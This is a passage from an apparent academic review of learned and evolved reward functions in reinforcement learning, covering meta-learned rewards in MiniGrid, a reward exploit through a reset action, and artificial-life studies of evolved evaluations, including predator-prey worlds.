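Knowledge from earlier lives can go into the policy instead of the reward, so that a new agent starts out knowing how to behave. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with two methods of this kind. RL² trains a recurrent policy over many lives to maximise the lifetime return, and the policy then adapts to each new life through its memory. MAML finds starting parameters from which a policy can adapt in a few updates.

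RL² did better than the learned reward. Its agents could cross the room and reach an object from the first episode, because an inborn policy takes effect at once, like a reflex. An inborn reward changes behaviour only as the agent learns from it, so agents with the learned reward began with random movements and had to learn everything. They eventually performed about as well as RL², and better than MAML.

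Learned rewards have an advantage over learned policies when the agent itself changes. In Random ABC, the researchers reversed the effects of the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The learned reward still trained new agents well, because it rewarded them for where they went, not for the action that took them there. The policies from RL² and MAML did poorly because they had learned which actions to take. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for Q-learners, although the search for the reward had used only a different type of learner. The RL² and MAML policies could not be used in either of these tests.

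Whether it is better to inherit a policy or a reward depends on what stays the same between lives. An inherited policy saves time if the body and the learning method stay the same, but a reward is more useful if they change and the same things remain worth seeking or avoiding. The diagonal moves did not change the goals of the task, but a new action can also let the agent exploit the reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), learning collapsed when the agent had a reset action that was absent from the search.

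More recent work shows that exploration can come from the policy, without any reward for novelty. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained agents with a long memory only to collect reward, in tasks that recur several times before changing. When given three slot machines of unknown value, the agents explored and did better than two standard exploration methods. They continued to explore even when training gave no credit for benefits in later episodes. In Random ABC, removing that credit hurt, but the two studies differ in task and type of agent.

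Researchers now train language models in a similar way to explore over repeated attempts, and their measures of success treat early losses differently. In *MAGE* (2026), the reward for each attempt is its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the score of the last attempt, so a disastrous start does not lower the total if the agent recovers. *MAGE* does discount later attempts, which gives early scores some weight. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) counts the successes over all attempts, so a harmless failure and a damaging one count the same. The lifetime return in Random ABC counts every loss in proportion to its size, which gives an agent more reason to be careful while it explores than either of the newer measures does.

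### From learned rewards to learned learning rules

Later work on learned rewards has mostly tried to make them practical. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) start with a designer's hint, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, and learn how much weight to give it. If the hint misleads the agent, the search can reduce its weight to zero. They assume that the agent's learning eventually settles and compute the gradient at that end point, which avoids tracing every update. As in *Eureka*, the objective therefore doesn't count mistakes the agent makes while learning.

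In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used meta-gradients to learn a reward for a walking robot with 29 joints. In simulation, the learned reward gave steadier walking than a hand-written one and kept the joints more reliably within their safety limits. The trained policy then ran on a real Unitree G1 robot without further training. The method can therefore work far beyond small grids. However, engineers had already chosen joint limits and balance as things to measure, so the result is not evidence that a search can discover a hazard unaided.

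Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods that change an added reward during learning. None of them both selected the reward by its measured effect on the outside return and guaranteed that the best policy would stay the best. Bahrpeyma treats this as a gap in the literature, not an impossibility. According to the review, the main drawback of learning rewards by gradient is the amount of computation required, and chance differences between training runs can obscure whether a reward helped.

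Meta-gradients can also train more than the reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020) used them to learn an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The rule was trained only on toy problems but worked reasonably well on Atari games. In its successor, DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*), a neural network sets the targets for each agent's learning, and meta-gradients from a large population of agents in different environments improve that network. The resulting rule matched or outperformed the best hand-designed rules on several benchmarks, including games not used in its training.

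DiscoRL keeps the environment's own reward and changes how agents learn from it. Some of its learned predictions are about large upcoming rewards, and others are about how random the agent's future choices will be. These predictions could support either exploration or caution. But because the learned rule is a single network, a researcher couldn't read off or delete a separate term for exploration or caution, as one can with the recency weight in the corridors.

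## Searched drives on a new task and with a new exploit

The reward that Zheng and colleagues learned still worked for agents with new actions or a different learning method, but what was worth seeking did not change in those tests. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Chase Metoyer ran a harder test by using a searched reward on a task that was not part of the search. A second test gave the agent a shortcut that was also absent from the search.

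### A reward built from four needs

Metoyer's agents act in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. An agent sees only a seven-by-seven block of squares and gets a task reward only when it finishes the task. Metoyer added an internal reward based on four needs. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. A different type of event relieves each need: seeing a view that is new in that episode, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling a door or box (for example, by opening it).

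Each need has a refill rate, which is how much it grows per step, a relief, which is how much its event reduces it, and a weight w. The weighted squares of the needs h add up to a drive V, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

$$V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1})$$

The weights can range from −1 to 1, and a negative weight penalizes the agent for the event. A search over the twelve numbers could therefore have selected a reward that discouraged new views. The reward it selected has four positive weights and is called the CMA-ES reward in the rest of this section, after the search method.

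| Event | Weight | Relief | Refill per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 |

At the start of an episode, every squared need is 0.25, so the drive is 0.25 × 2.558 = 0.6395. If the agent picks up a key on its first step, and this also gives it a new view, the view need would become 0.5 + 0.0039 − 0.928 and the pickup need 0.5 − 0.633. Both are negative, so both needs stop at 0. The other two needs stay at 0.5, and the drive falls to 0.25 × (0.966 + 0.406) = 0.343. The reward for the step is 0.6395 − 0.343 = 0.2965.

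A second pickup in the same episode earns nothing, because the pickup need is already at 0 and never refills. The same applies to drops and toggles. The view need does refill, from 0 to 1 in about 258 steps. An agent that goes 100 steps without a new view loses about 0.08 in small deductions and gets it back with the next new view. This part of the reward is a novelty term. The reward could not contain a danger term, because the tasks have no hazards and none of the four events signals one.

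### Choosing the rewards

The search used two training tasks. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In UnlockPickup, it must fetch an object from behind a locked door. Metoyer used two search methods and tried 120 candidate rewards with each. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it toward those that scored best. Random search draws candidates uniformly from the whole range.

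Each candidate was used to train six new agents with PPO, three per task, for about two million steps each. The candidate's score was the agents' average "area", which is the success rate averaged over all of training. An agent that always fails in the first half of training and always succeeds in the second has an area of 0.5. Like lifetime fitness, area penalises slow learning, though an agent that fails an episode loses only the success it would have had in that episode.

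These trials took 1,440 training runs. Another 120 runs re-tested the three best candidates from each method on ten new random seeds per task, and the candidate with the highest re-test score was each method's winner.

| Method | Scores in the search | Scores on re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

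In the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist, but the order reversed on re-testing. Luck in the search could explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but it should have inflated the random-search scores too, and those rose. The two methods used different seeds, so some sets of seeds may have been easier than others.

Metoyer published the search protocol and all the main later tests in a public repository before the search began. This prevented choosing favourable comparisons after seeing the results, a real risk with so many runs and such noisy scores.

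### The held-out task

The held-out task was KeyCorridorS3R2. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door and explore to find the key in another room. Metoyer trained 20 new agents with each reward on each of the three tasks. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

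| Reward | Held-out task | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES reward | 0.457 (4 solved) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Random-search reward | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Task reward plus a novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

*Mean area, with the number of runs solved out of 20.*

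On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward beat the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone, by margins too large to attribute to chance. Both searched rewards helped, even though this task was not used to select them. However, the new task closely resembles the two old ones. All three involve finding a key and opening a locked door, and the CMA-ES reward gives a bonus for the first pickup and the first toggle in each episode.

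Novelty probably contributed little to the transfer, since the novelty bonus alone raised the area only from 0.004 to 0.064. But Metoyer did not measure the view need's contribution directly by removing it from the CMA-ES reward and retraining.

The large weight on dropping things is harder to interpret. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, so a reward for dropping might help in UnlockPickup and the held-out task, where the agent has to put down the key before it can take the target. But the random-search candidates that rewarded drops scored lower on average (0.105) than those that penalised them (0.171). The random-search winner penalises drops very slightly, and the tests showed no reliable difference between it and the CMA-ES reward on the two training tasks.

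The last row of the table shows a reward that Metoyer (2026) designed by hand in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. It has three needs that refill: exploring, grasping and opening. In the key corridor, only picking up a key relieves the need to grasp, and only opening the locked door relieves the need to open. With this reward, agents solved the held-out task in all 20 runs, so knowing which events matter helped more than this search did.

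One possible reason is that the corridor has several doors. The agent has to open the door to the key's room before it can unlock the other one, and doing so may use up the only bonus the CMA-ES reward gives for opening a door. Metoyer suggests this explanation but did not test it, and the hand-designed reward differs from the CMA-ES reward both in which events it counts and in how its needs refill. In UnlockPickup, where any pickup or door counted, the hand-designed reward did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

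### A button that empties every need

MiniGrid agents have a "done" action that normally does nothing in these tasks. In the exploit test, it reset all four needs to zero. Metoyer used the CMA-ES reward to train 40 new agents on DoorKey-8x8, 20 with this reset and 20 without.

The drive is zero when every need is zero, so a reset gives the agent a reward equal to the whole current drive. On the first step this is 0.6395, which is more than twice the reward for picking up the key and exactly equals the combined reward for the agent's first new view, pickup, drop and toggle. Once the agent has pressed the button, pickups, drops and toggles earn nothing for the rest of the episode, because their needs are already zero and don't refill. The agent therefore loses the rewards that would have guided it to the key and the door.

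Metoyer had predicted in advance that performance would collapse if the reward for a reset on the first step was positive. With the reset available, the mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and solved runs fell from 20 to 4. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 0.286 on the same task, so the searched reward seems to have become worse than no internal reward. That comparison is less reliable because it used different seeds and was not planned.

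Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions, so they had not become fixated on it. Their behaviour stayed fairly close to random. They still collected an average of 0.637 in internal reward per episode, compared with 0.592 for the agents that had no reset and learned the task.

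Under this reward function, an agent can also earn more by solving the task than by giving up on it. The internal rewards in an episode add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent can never collect more than 0.6395 in internal reward, however often it presses. Solving the task adds nearly 1 more. In the earlier study, the shortest solution to a DoorKey-8x8 grid typically took 17 steps. An agent that pressed once and then followed a route of that length would earn about 1.6, two and a half times as much as it could without solving the task.

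The earlier study showed this more thoroughly for the hand-designed reward. An agent that did not solve the task could earn at most 0.75, while the best route that included a reset and still solved the task earned at least 1.46 on all 200 sampled layouts. Yet agents solved DoorKey-8x8 in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a smaller key corridor, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

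Metoyer suggests that the reset makes the internal reward too easy to get. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so it collects almost all the internal reward without learning anything. The reward for reaching the goal is rare by comparison, and PPO rescales its learning signals within each batch, so the frequent rewards from the button may obscure it. This explanation is also untested, though it fits the training records, in which nearly all the agents reached the goal by chance early on but few began to learn how to get there.

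A large enough penalty for pressing the button fixed the problem. Agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 runs with a penalty of 0.1.

### Changing the seed, the physics or the type of task

Other recent searches have tested their results under milder changes. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed little more than the random seed for the test. The added reward combined signals for having any effect on the world, for novelty and for being close to the goal. Four evolutionary methods searched for how the weights on these signals should change during training, and all scored candidates on a single seed.

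On the smaller key corridor, the schedules from two of the methods scored zero on seven of ten seeds. The CMA-ES schedule had an average return of 0.902, compared with 0.871 for the task reward alone. Novelty had the largest weight at the start of every winning schedule, which fits the idea that curiosity is most useful early in life. But the searches scored each reward on one seed, and some picked a reward that suited only that seed.

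A search can also score rewards by how well learners perform under varied conditions. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots trained under one set of physical conditions. CMA-ES adjusted an added reward according to how well the trained robots did under 25 other sets, which varied properties such as mass and friction. On 100 unseen sets from the same range, the resulting policies beat ordinary PPO on all four robots, raising the average return for a one-legged hopper from 622 to 1,674. Performance held up fairly well when one physical property went beyond the range used in the search, but dropped sharply when two did.

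Some of that gain may come from selecting policies rather than from changing the reward. In each round, the method trained 60 policies and started the next round from the best one, which could improve performance even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same procedure with a fixed reward as a control.

In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents on four types of household task in a text-based world, then tested them on two others. A second, smaller language model learned to write reward formulas that combined a check for success with scores for the agent's early, middle and late steps. The agents succeeded in 65.0 or 76.4 per cent of attempts at the new tasks, depending on the version of the method, compared with 29.7 per cent for agents rewarded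 only for success. Agents rewarded with a simple average of the same scores succeeded in only 30.5 per cent, so the way the formula combined the scores mattered.

These agents did not train again on the new tasks, so the result shows that what they had learned carried over, whereas Metoyer's held-out test measured whether a new agent could learn a new task from the reward. Cheng and colleagues also found a clearer advantage over random search than Metoyer did. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best reward their method found led to 79.2 per cent correct answers, compared with 76.5 per cent for the best from random search.

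Random search may have kept up in MiniGrid because a good reward required only a few correct choices. Metoyer suggests four: positive weights on pickups and toggles, and no refill for either. A random draw had an even chance of getting each one right, so about one candidate in sixteen would have had all four.

### Selecting against an exploit

Metoyer concludes that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains". This partly follows from the definition of the optimal reward problem. If no environment in the search has a reset button, agents' responses to one cannot affect any candidate's score. The experiment also shows that the damage can wipe out the reward's entire benefit.

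Metoyer tested one reward with one type of learner on one task, and pressing the button carried no penalty, so other searched rewards might not fail in this way. Metoyer did not test the random-search reward, which might have done better because its weights would give only 0.175 for a reset on the first step.

The practical advice is to include foreseeable exploits in the search, and there is some indirect evidence that this could work. The earlier hand-designed reward had another loophole because its need to grasp refilled. When the needs refilled quickly, agents in DoorKey-8x8 repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, in 18 of 20 runs at one refill rate. The later search also allowed this exploit, and the winning reward prevented it by having no refill for pickups, drops or toggles. This may be partly luck, since one in eight random candidates would also have no refill for any of the three.

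The reward formula also allows a defence against the reset. If the drop need had a weight of −1 and a relief of only 0.01, an ordinary drop would reduce the agent's reward by about 0.01, but a reset, which empties the need completely, would reduce it by 0.25 on the first step. If the other three weights added up to 1, that loss would cancel the rest of the reward from the reset. The random-search reward has a weak version of this defence, with a drop weight of −0.106 and a relief of 0.014. Running the search again with the button present would show whether selection can find a stronger version, and whether such a reward still helps agents learn the task.

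## Rewards evolved in populations that live and die

In Metoyer's experiments, as in all the earlier searches, a computer program scored each reward function and used the scores to decide which ones to keep. Animal evolution has no such scoring step, so some researchers have built worlds in which agents eat, reproduce and die. In these worlds, a reward function becomes common only because the agents that inherit it leave more offspring.

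### Selection without a score

An agent in such a world typically uses energy to move and gains energy by eating. It dies when its energy runs out and reproduces when it has enough to spare. Its offspring inherit its reward function with small random changes. Learning within a lifetime works as before, but nobody specifies a fitness formula or runs the outer search.

This makes the outer search much noisier. Singh and colleagues averaged each agent's results over many sampled worlds before comparing reward functions. In a living population, a new reward function starts with a single carrier, which may die by bad luck before it reproduces. Suppose agents with the usual reward leave one child each on average, while those with the new reward leave 1.05, and the number of children varies at random (following a Poisson distribution). The probability p that the new reward's line never dies out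 satisfies

$$p = 1 - e^{-1.05\,p}$$

which gives p ≈ 0.094. A reward function that raises reproduction by 5 per cent therefore disappears more than nine times in ten, and it may have to arise many times before it spreads.

Most of the earlier agents lived out their full lifetimes whatever happened to them. In these populations, an agent killed young loses all the children it would have had later, so hazards can affect which rewards spread even if the researchers' score includes no penalty for death or injury.

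### Ackley and Littman's world

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early world of this kind, described in *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991). Their paper gave few of the settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo set out to supply both in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and they rebuilt the world and published the code. The settings and survival times below are from their version.

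The world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares containing agents, carnivores, plants, trees and walls. An agent has up to 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 on each move, so a full supply lasts 333 moves. A plant provides 100 units, and meat from a corpse provides 50. Reproduction requires 60 units and uses up 50, so one plant provides enough energy for roughly one child.

An agent also starts with a health score of at most 1. Being attacked by a carnivore or walking into a wall lowers the score by 0.1, so ten such injuries would kill an agent with a score of 1 if it did not recover in between. Unlike walls, carnivores move, chasing any agent they can see and otherwise wandering at random.

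Carnivores can see six squares away and agents only four, so a carnivore can start chasing an agent before the agent sees it. Carnivores can't see an agent in a tree, but the agent can't move around until it climbs down.

### An inherited evaluation

Each agent inherits the weights of two single-layer neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and its weights change as the agent learns. The evaluation network turns the same information into a single number for how good the situation is, and its weights stay the same for life.

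The reward at each step is the change in the evaluation:

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here x is what the agent senses and E is the output of the evaluation network. Learning makes the last action more likely in that situation if the evaluation has gone up, and less likely if it has gone down. The size of the change does not affect the update. The agent repeats the update up to 20 times, stopping early if the action network produces the successful action again or, after a failure, a different action.

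The learning rule does not use survival time, although Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent as maximising it. Survival and reproduction determine which evaluations spread, and the evaluations determine what the agents learn. In terms of the optimal reward problem, survival and reproduction are the fitness, and the change in evaluation is the reward.

When food and a carnivore lie in the same direction, an aversion to carnivores has to outweigh the attraction of food to keep the agent away. The networks receive a number for the proximity of a carnivore in each direction, which is 0 if none is in view, 0.5 if it is four squares away and 1 if it is on the next square. Each step closer adds 1/6. Plants are represented in the same way. Suppose the evaluation network gives plants to the north a weight of 1 and carnivores to the north a weight of −2. If the agent steps north toward one of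 each, the weighted sum changes by (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6, so learning discourages the step. If the carnivore weight is only −0.5, the sum rises by 1/12 and learning encourages the step.

A negative weight on carnivores would be a danger term. The network also has inputs for the agent's own health and for whether it is in a tree. A positive weight on health would act like pain, penalising an injury when it happened, and a positive weight on being in a tree would reward shelter whether or not a carnivore was near. Selection could produce any of these weights but not a novelty term, because the inputs describe only the present moment.

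The evaluation network is more like a value function than like the reward functions in earlier experiments. The rewards over a lifetime add up to the last evaluation minus the first, much as potential-based bonuses do. But Ackley and Littman's agents respond only to the latest change, so they learn to move toward whatever raises their evaluation immediately. With a danger term, an agent could therefore learn to turn away from a carnivore in view, but not to avoid an earlier move that led to the encounter.

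### Learning and evolution, together and apart

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that did only one. They also tested agents with fixed random weights and agents that moved at random. Populations that did both lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo found the same order in 4,000 trials of each type. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used two if-then rules in place of each neural network. The rules' conditions can be partly true, and the second rule applies to the extent that the first does not.

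| Type of population | Neural networks: mean survival in steps | Still alive at step 2,000 | Rules: mean survival in steps | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% | 1,277 | 22.6% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% | 1,149 | 13.8% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% | 1,013 | 6.4% |
| Fixed weights | 905 | 3.3% | – | – |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% | – | – |

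*The means count populations still alive at the end as having survived for 2,000 steps.*

For agents with neural networks, adding evolution to learning increased survival by only 61 steps, or about 6 per cent. Replacing the networks with rules increased survival by 202 steps. Agents that evolved but did not learn did worse than agents that moved at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps was too little time for selection to produce good inborn behaviour.

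Even the 61 steps may not come from better evaluations, because evolution could also have improved the starting weights of the action network. A researcher could separate the two effects by letting the evaluation evolve but giving every newborn a random action network. This would be close to the design of Singh and colleagues.

The survival times are also weak evidence of how the agents evaluated carnivores, because a population can last by breeding quickly as well as by avoiding attacks. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not report the evolved evaluation weights, which would show directly whether approaching a carnivore raised or lowered the agents' evaluations.

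### How good behaviour can shield a bad evaluation

Ackley and Littman reported two effects of learning and evolution on each other in runs of more than three million steps, at least 1,500 times as long as the trials in the table.

One was the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour gradually becomes inborn. Suppose the evaluation favours plants, so each agent learns to approach them. An agent whose starting weights make it approach plants has less to learn, eats sooner and probably leaves more offspring. Over many generations, the population comes to approach plants from birth, although no agent passes on what it learned.

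The other effect was shielding, in which a well-adapted action network can protect a badly adapted evaluation from selection. Suppose a population has evolved to turn away from carnivores from birth, and a mutation then changes one agent's carnivore weight from negative to positive. Its evaluation now favours approaching carnivores, but its inborn behaviour still keeps it away from them. The mutation therefore does little harm at first, and selection does little to remove it. By chance, such mutations can become common, until most of the population avoids carnivores while carrying an evaluation that favours approaching them.

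This protection must have a limit, because whenever such an agent moves away from a carnivore, its evaluation falls and learning makes it less likely to flee next time. Rehearsal speeds this up, since one encounter can lead to as many as 20 updates. Shielding can presumably last only if encounters are too rare, or lives too short, for learning to undo the inborn response.

Shielding makes behaviour a poor guide to whether a danger term has evolved. Even if every agent in a population flees from carnivores, the inherited evaluation might penalise approaching them, reward it or do neither. The only way to tell would be to reset the action networks and retrain the agents. If the evaluation rewarded approaching carnivores, the agents would learn to approach them.

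A danger term can therefore also disappear because it worked. At first, each generation learns to flee through the danger term. Selection then builds fleeing into the action network, and little prevents the danger term from decaying. This could harm the agents if their bodies later changed, because the reflex might then produce the wrong movements, as the inherited policies did when Zheng and colleagues reversed the movement actions in Random ABC.

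The optimal reward experiments avoid shielding because their agents start each life with no useful behaviour, so a bad reward soon leads to bad behaviour and lowers fitness. Later population experiments can also make the reward a larger part of what agents inherit. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), for example, agents inherit the weights of their reward functions and learn by PPO during their lives.

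### Robots that found the sight of a battery rewarding

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya brought evolved rewards to physical robots with their Cyber Rodents, which recharge from battery packs and "mate" by exchanging software. *Evolution of rewards and learning mechanisms in Cyber Rodents* (2011) combines learning in each robot with "embodied evolution", in which the robots reproduce among themselves instead of in a separate computer simulation.

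These robots depend more on their designers than Ackley and Littman's agents do. The designers supplied three main extrinsic rewards, for avoiding collisions, recharging and mating. The robots evolved additional, intrinsic rewards based on what they saw. In the hardware experiments, these included suitable rewards for the visual properties of battery packs and potential mates, which led the robots to approach both.

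Seeing a battery is an intermediate good for the robot, like water for a thirsty animal. Rewarding the robot for seeing one helps guide it to its first battery, which it would otherwise have to find by undirected exploration. This reward need not include a novelty term.

The experiment provides no comparable evidence about danger. The designers supplied a reward for avoiding collisions, so the robots did not have to evolve one. To test whether they could, a researcher would have to remove that reward and let collisions reduce a robot's chances of recharging and mating. If the robots then evolved a penalty for the sight of a nearby obstacle, selection would have produced a danger term.

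Like the battery reward, an obstacle penalty could have evolved even alongside the collision reward, because it would give the robot feedback before contact. But the reported intrinsic rewards all promoted approach. Perhaps collisions happened so often that the robots could learn about them without extra guidance, whereas a robot might go a long time without reaching a battery or a mate by chance.

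### Rewards that parents revise

In Ackley and Littman's world, a parent's experience does not affect the evaluation its offspring inherit. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried a system in which it does.

Bailey's agents, called Ents, live on a simulated surface of 20 by 20 metres. Plants get energy from light, and Ents eat plants, processed food and sometimes each other. Every action uses energy. An Ent can starve, die in a collision, be eaten by another Ent or die of old age. Reproduction takes two parents, and the offspring inherit physical traits from both.

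An Ent's reward function has several components, each with a coefficient that sets how rewarding that component is. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. It revises both based on its own experience and passes the revised versions to its offspring. Bailey calls this RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. Biologists would call it Lamarckian inheritance, because offspring receive changes that a parent acquired during its life.

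Bailey chose this design to avoid fixing the agents' goals. One alternative would be to reward an Ent for each surviving child, but it would have to perform a long series of actions before it received any reward. Another would be a standing reward for curiosity, but Bailey objects that this puts exploration above everything else and could lead agents to abandon useful behaviour for something new. The hidden-worm agents did well with a strong reward of this kind, but nothing in their world could harm them.

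In the experiments, the population of Ents had harmful and beneficial options. The Ents gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but proved harmful, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items in their world. These changes came from their revised rewards, without intervention by Bailey.

An Ent can give up a harmful behaviour without acquiring a danger term. The reward for the behaviour only has to fall below the reward for the alternatives. It need not become a penalty, and the Ent does not have to recognise anything in its surroundings as a hazard. A stronger test would be to introduce a visible threat that the Ents had not met before, then check whether their offspring were born with a lower reward for approaching it.

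Lamarckian inheritance should help most when harm is survivable. An Ent that becomes ill or weak from bad food can still have children and pass on a lower coefficient for eating it. An Ent that dies at its first encounter with a predator cannot pass that experience on. Ordinary selection can still work in that case, because Ents whose inherited rewards already keep them away from predators leave more offspring.

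The Ents also learn their behaviour collectively. This probably makes learning faster, but it may weaken selection on individual rewards. If an Ent with unusual coefficients behaves much like the others because they share what they learn, its coefficients will have less effect on how many children it leaves. Revision by parents may therefore account for more of the adaptation than selection does. An experiment that turned off the revisions but kept reproduction and random mutation would show how much the revisions contribute.

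Bailey does not claim that the Ents' rewards are optimal. Bailey assumes that a measure of success exists in principle, but that nobody can observe it or write it down for a complex, changing world. Bailey also accepts that the process may settle on rewards that are only adequate, since real organisms often inherit poor designs or get stuck in bad habits.

### An optimum that moves

The definition of the optimal reward problem assumes a fixed distribution of environments. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption fails when all the agents are evolving. From the point of view of agent i, the other agents are part of the environment. What happens after it takes an action depends partly on their policies, which the paper writes as π⁻ⁱ:

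$$E^i = p(s^i_{t+1}\mid s^i_t,\,a^i_t,\,\pi^{-i})$$

Agent i has a well-defined optimal reward if the other agents never change, because its environment then stays the same. When the others are also learning and evolving, they change that environment and, with it, the best reward for agent i. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that the evolution of rewards has no clear stopping point.

The best reward can depend on other agents' rewards. In a small example, ten agents feed in two places. The left one produces 6 portions of food a day and the right one 4, and the agents in each place share its food equally. If all ten have a reward function that favours the left, each gets 0.6 of a portion. A single agent that preferred the right would get 4, but its advantage shrinks as its descendants inherit the same preference. When six agents prefer the left and four the right, everyone gets exactly 1 portion.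 No agent would then gain by switching, because it would get 0.8 after moving to the right or 0.86 after moving to the left.

There is no best preference in this example until one knows what the other agents prefer. Let ρ be the current mix of reward functions in the population, and let W(r, ρ) be the expected number of offspring of an agent with reward function r in that population. The best reward is then

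$$r^{*}(\rho) = \arg\max_{r} W(r,\rho)$$

As the best reward spreads, ρ changes, and a different reward may become the best. The population can come to rest only if every reward function still present does as well as any alternative would. The example with two feeding places has such a resting point, so the objection does not mean that evolved rewards must keep changing. Predators and prey may have none, because a change that makes predators better hunters can change which reward is best for prey, and the prey's response can then change which is best for predators.

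Unlike the optimal reward, a resting point also isn't guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as the fitness-based reward. A reward can spread through a population because it helps its carriers at the expense of others, even if it makes the whole population worse off. For example, some agents might evolve a preference for young plants and eat them before the plants can spread. These agents get food that slower agents would have eaten later, so the preference may become common, but by then there may be less food for everyone.

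Abrantes and colleagues propose to avoid the moving target by keeping the reward fixed, while the agents' behaviour can keep changing as their rivals improve. Their method, Evolution via Evolutionary Reward, rewards agents for the survival and reproduction of their genes. It extends the usual idea of a team, whose members either cooperate fully or not at all, to a family, whose members cooperate more the more closely they are related. A full sibling shares half of an agent's genes on average and a first cousin an eighth, so the sibling counts for more.

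This approach needs only one search, which is carried out by learning. In two simple simulated worlds, it produced agents that survived and reproduced their genes better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Abrantes and colleagues attribute such advantages to using information from each step of an agent's life, which evolutionary algorithms discard.

The reward that Abrantes and colleagues propose is close to the fitness-based reward used as the baseline in earlier experiments. They call it "aligned" with fitness but do not claim that it is the best reward for their agents. A limited agent might do better if it were also rewarded for something easier to learn from, such as approaching food. The comparison with an evolutionary algorithm does not test this. Animals also could not use the reward directly, because it comes from a simulator outside the agent that has information about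 who is related to whom.

The objection applies more to some parts of a reward function than to others. In the rebuilt version of Ackley and Littman's world, the agents evolve but the carnivores follow a fixed rule. Competition for plants changes as the agents change, and a hungrier population might do better to take more risks to reach food, so the best size of a penalty on carnivores can change. But an attack removes the same amount of health whatever the other agents do, so the best sign may well stay negative.

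## Evolving fear in a world of predators and prey

In the rebuilt version of Ackley and Littman's world, the agents evolve but the carnivores do not. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025, revised 2026), Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya let the predators learn and evolve too. Each agent inherits a number that sets how rewarding the sight of a predator is. If selection makes this number negative in prey, it has produced a danger term whose size the researchers can read directly.

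### Bodies, energy, births and deaths

The study extends the predator-free world of *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024). The numerical settings below come from that model.

An agent is a disc on a flat, walled surface. It moves by pushing with the left and right sides of its body, and it collides with other objects as a solid body would. Sensors covering 120 degrees in front of it detect the type and distance of the closest object. The agent also senses touch, its own movement and its store of energy. It eats by touching food with its mouth, which covers part of its front.

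A piece of food supplies 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per step to stay alive and about 0.0023 more when it pushes with full force on both sides. One piece of food therefore lasts a resting agent 1,000 steps and an agent pushing with full force about 300. New food appears at random places.

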